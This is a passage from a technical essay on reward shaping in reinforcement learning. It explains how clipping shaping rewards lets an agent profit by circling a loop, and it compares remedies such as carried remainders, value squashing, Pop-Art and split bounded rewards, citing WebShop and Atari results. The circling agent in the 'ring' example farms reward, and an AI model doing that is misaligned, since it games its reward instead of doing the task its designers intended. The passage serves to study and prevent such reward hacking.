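| D → A | −3.1 | −1 | −2.1 | −1 | −2.1 |
| **One lap** | −0.4 | **+1.7** | | **−0.4** | |

The first lap still earns +1.7, but 2.1 of its losses have not yet been deducted. The agent takes those losses at the start of the second lap and then builds up the same amount again, so every later lap earns −0.4. An agent that does $n$ laps and then enters the goal earns $3.7 - 0.4n$, so it should go straight to the goal.

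The method guarantees that, without discounting, the total reward the agent receives equals the sum of the combined rewards minus the final remainder. The cancellation is exact if the remainder is zero when the episode ends.

That condition can fail. Suppose the ring's only door to the goal is at A, where the agent starts. Entering at once earns 1 after clipping. If the agent does a lap first, it earns 1.7 and arrives with a remainder of −2.1. Adding that to the goal's reward of 10 leaves 7.9, which is still clipped to 1, so the agent gets 2.7 in total and does one lap before finishing. A second lap would lower its total by 0.4. Carrying the remainder therefore limits the agent to one lap here, but it doesn't restore the optimal policy.

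Discounting causes a different problem, because a later loss reduces the agent's return by less. Each step of delay on a debt of $|m|$ raises the return by about $(1-\gamma)|m|$. On the ring at $\gamma = 0.99$, this gain is about 0.02 per lap, far less than the step penalties. It would matter in tasks with large debts and no step penalty.

The designer can remove this advantage by charging interest, which means dividing the remainder by $\gamma$ at each step:

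$$m_{t+1} = \frac{x_t + m_t - p_t}{\gamma}.$$

Rearranging gives $p_t = x_t - \gamma m_{t+1} + m_t$, which is the combined reward plus a second potential-based shaping reward with potential $-m$. The theorem then applies as long as the remainder stays bounded, counts as part of the state and is zero when the episode ends. A nonzero remainder at the end breaks the guarantee in the same way as a nonzero potential at a final state. Because the remainder is divided by $\gamma$ at each step, it can also grow too large to clear. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 1, a remainder above 100 in magnitude grows by more in each step than the bounded reward can remove.

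The agent needs to observe the remainder because the same step can earn different rewards. On the ring, moving from A to B earns 0.9 on the first lap and −1 on later ones. An agent that doesn't know the remainder may estimate from its first climbs that A is worth 3.7. It would then value the fall at $-1 + 3.7 = 2.7$ and the goal at 1, so it would go back to A. Later laps would lower its estimate of A, but episodes that go straight to the goal could raise it again.

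Chen and colleagues implemented a carried remainder for their progress reward and tested the code, but they didn't use it in any reported run. In their three-condition example, the agent completes a lap by breaking a finished condition, repairing it and verifying it again. If the remainder starts at zero, these steps would earn −0.3, −0.033 and +0.3. Carrying the remainder therefore lowers the lap's return from +0.3 to −0.033, with +0.033 carried forward.

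Another drawback is that carrying reward over shifts part of the credit for finding the product to later clicks. In the HDMI purchase, opening the right product raises the potential by 0.75, so 0.45 carries over. The agent then earns 0.3 instead of 0.125 for each of the clicks on size and color, and 0.1 instead of zero for buying. The total is 1, which matches the final potential.

The designer could instead make a single correction at the end of the episode. In a separate set of WebShop runs, Chen and colleagues adjusted the last reward so that each episode's discounted total equaled the environment's own return. An agent can't raise this total by circling, even if earlier rewards were clipped. But the last reward has no fixed limit. If only the shaping rewards on the ring were clipped, an agent that did 24 laps and climbed back to D would have collected 51 from them, and the last reward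 would have to subtract all 51.

WebShop's limit of 15 actions keeps that adjustment small. After training with this reward, the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, bought the right item in 88.3% of attempts, compared with 86.8% after equally long training without it. The smaller model showed no clear difference. An agent can therefore learn with this kind of settlement, but the runs didn't test whether it prevents farming.

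### Compressing value estimates

A designer can also shrink the learner's training targets and leave the rewards alone. The method of Pohlen and colleagues does this by storing the squashed value $h(Q)$ in place of $Q$. The training target is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[h\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}\bigl(Q(s',a')\bigr)\Bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $r$ would be the combined reward if the designer used shaping. Their $h$ grows roughly like a square root at first, so it turns a value of 10 into 2.4 and a value of 1,000 into 41.

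The ring's best policy stays the same under this change. At D, entering the goal has an undiscounted value of 7, and taking another lap before finishing has a value of 6.6. Squashing turns these into 1.90 and 1.82, so entering the goal is still better. But the difference shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.08, which makes it easier for errors in the network's estimates to obscure it.

When outcomes are random, squashing can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose one action gives 10 or 0 with equal probability and then ends the episode, while another always gives 4. The first action is worth 5 on average, but its average squashed value is 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the certain 4, so the agent chooses the second.

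Shaping can then also change the decision. If the state has potential 10 and both actions end the episode, shaping subtracts 10 from every outcome. The agent then prefers the gamble even to a certain reward of 6, because the gamble's value of −1.21 is higher than $h(-4) = -1.28$. Exact shaping would not have changed the choice.

Convergence is also uncertain in tasks with randomness. Pohlen and colleagues prove convergence there when $\gamma$ is less than 1 divided by the product of the maximum slopes of $h$ and its inverse. Those slopes are 0.51 and 100, so $\gamma$ would have to be below about 0.02. They trained with $\gamma = 0.999$ and left the gap between that value and the proof's bound for later work.

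The algorithm still learned well, beating an average human player on 40 of 42 Atari games with a larger network and help from human demonstrations. In a test on six games without the squashing, training remained stable but performance was significantly worse. The games used no shaping rewards, so these results support the method as a way to handle large rewards but don't test its effect on loops.

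### Rescaling the targets with Pop-Art

Pop-Art avoids the problem with gambles because it only shifts and rescales. Van Hasselt and colleagues normalize a target $Y$ as

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and spread of the targets. The average of the rescaled outcomes is the same as the rescaled average, so random outcomes don't distort the comparison between actions. The shaping rewards enter the targets unaltered and can cancel.

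Suppose the network outputs 2 with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 5$, which represents a value of $5 \times 2 + 0 = 10$. If the statistics change to $\mu = 4$ and $\sigma = 10$, the algorithm adjusts the last layer to output 0.6, so the value is still $10 \times 0.6 + 4 = 10$.

Pop-Art also limits the targets, even when the rewards aren't known in advance. If each new target has weight $\beta$ in the running statistics, no normalized target can exceed $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/\beta}$ in size. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the limit is just under 100.

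This scheme can fail when rewards grow during a task. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) introduces a game that starts as Pong, where each point is worth 1, and switches to Atlantis after the player scores 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. The Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond Pong, probably because the large rewards raised $\sigma$ so much that the Pong rewards became almost negligible in training. An agent with squashed values made some progress in Atlantis. Both agents failed in a version of Pong where the reward doubled with every point scored.

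Small shaping rewards on the way to a very large goal reward could fade in the same way. The guarantee about optimal policies would still hold, but the agent might lose the guidance the shaping was meant to provide.

### Splitting a reward into bounded parts

Dann and Thangarajah propose a method that does bound the rewards. It splits each reward into parts between −1 and 1, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. The first part covers the first unit of the reward, the second the next two, and the third the next four. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because $1 + 2 + 4 \times 0.875 = 6.5$. The network learns a separate value for each part, and the agent acts on their weighted sum.

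On the ring, the split looks like this:

| Step | Combined reward | Part with weight 1 | Part with weight 2 | Part with weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each climbing step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D → A | −3.1 | −1 | −1 | −0.025 |
| **One lap, after weighting** | −0.4 | +1.7 | −2 | −0.1 |

The first part is the reward clipped at ±1, and its return over a lap is +1.7. The other two parts contain the 2.1 in losses that clipping discards, so the weighted total is −0.4.

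The designer has to choose how many parts to use, and the method clips any reward too large for them. If each part has twice the weight of the one before, 21 parts cover rewards up to about two million. Within that range, the table-based version of the algorithm behaves exactly like ordinary Q-learning. The algorithm must update all parts with the same next action, the one with the highest weighted sum. If each part chose its own best action, the first part would learn the value of circling.

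With a neural network, errors in the parts with large weights can dominate the sum. The deep version still made considerable progress on both modified Pong games. On six standard Atari games, it comfortably beat both comparison methods on three and lost to one of them on one game.

### Bounds in recent systems

In 2021, Dann and Thangarajah described squashed values as the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari, and named Agent57, then the leading agent, as an example. Their description covers only Atari at that time, so it doesn't establish what most systems do now.

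Two training setups from 2026 use other methods. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used `VecNormalize`. Chen and colleagues combined their clipped progress reward with GiGPO, which has no value network, so squashing and Pop-Art have no value estimates to act on.

GiGPO's normalization already limits the training signal after the rewards are added together. In a group of eight, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation can't produce a score above about 2.65. Chen and colleagues added clipping to keep progress rewards on a similar scale to the outcome reward, but their potential never changes by more than 1 in a step. The unclipped version did best on WebShop, which suggests that a designer in this position should first try training without clipping.

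### Why dropping losses or discounting more doesn't solve it

Dropping negative shaping rewards makes the problem worse, because every loop on which the potential changes then gives the agent a positive total before any base penalties. A designer can drop them without making loops profitable only by adding memory. For example, the agent could receive shaping reward only when it exceeds the highest potential it has reached in the current episode. On the ring, it would receive 3 for the first climb and nothing for later ones. The agent couldn't collect this reward repeatedly, but it could still take a detour to collect it once, unless the designer subtracted it on the last step of the episode.

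Lowering the discount factor makes circling less attractive, but it also reduces the value of the goal. On the ring, $\gamma$ had to fall below about 0.86.

Pohlen and colleagues instead raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, because rewards in the game Montezuma's Revenge can be several hundred steps apart. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value at 0.999, 5% at 0.99, and practically none at 0.86.

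A lower discount factor also weakens the shaping, because $\gamma$ appears in $F$. On the ring, the combined reward for the step from C to D is $3\gamma - 2 - 0.1$, which is negative when $\gamma$ is below 0.7. The designer could keep the old $\gamma$ in $F$ and lower it only in the return, but then the shaping rewards would no longer cancel even without clipping.
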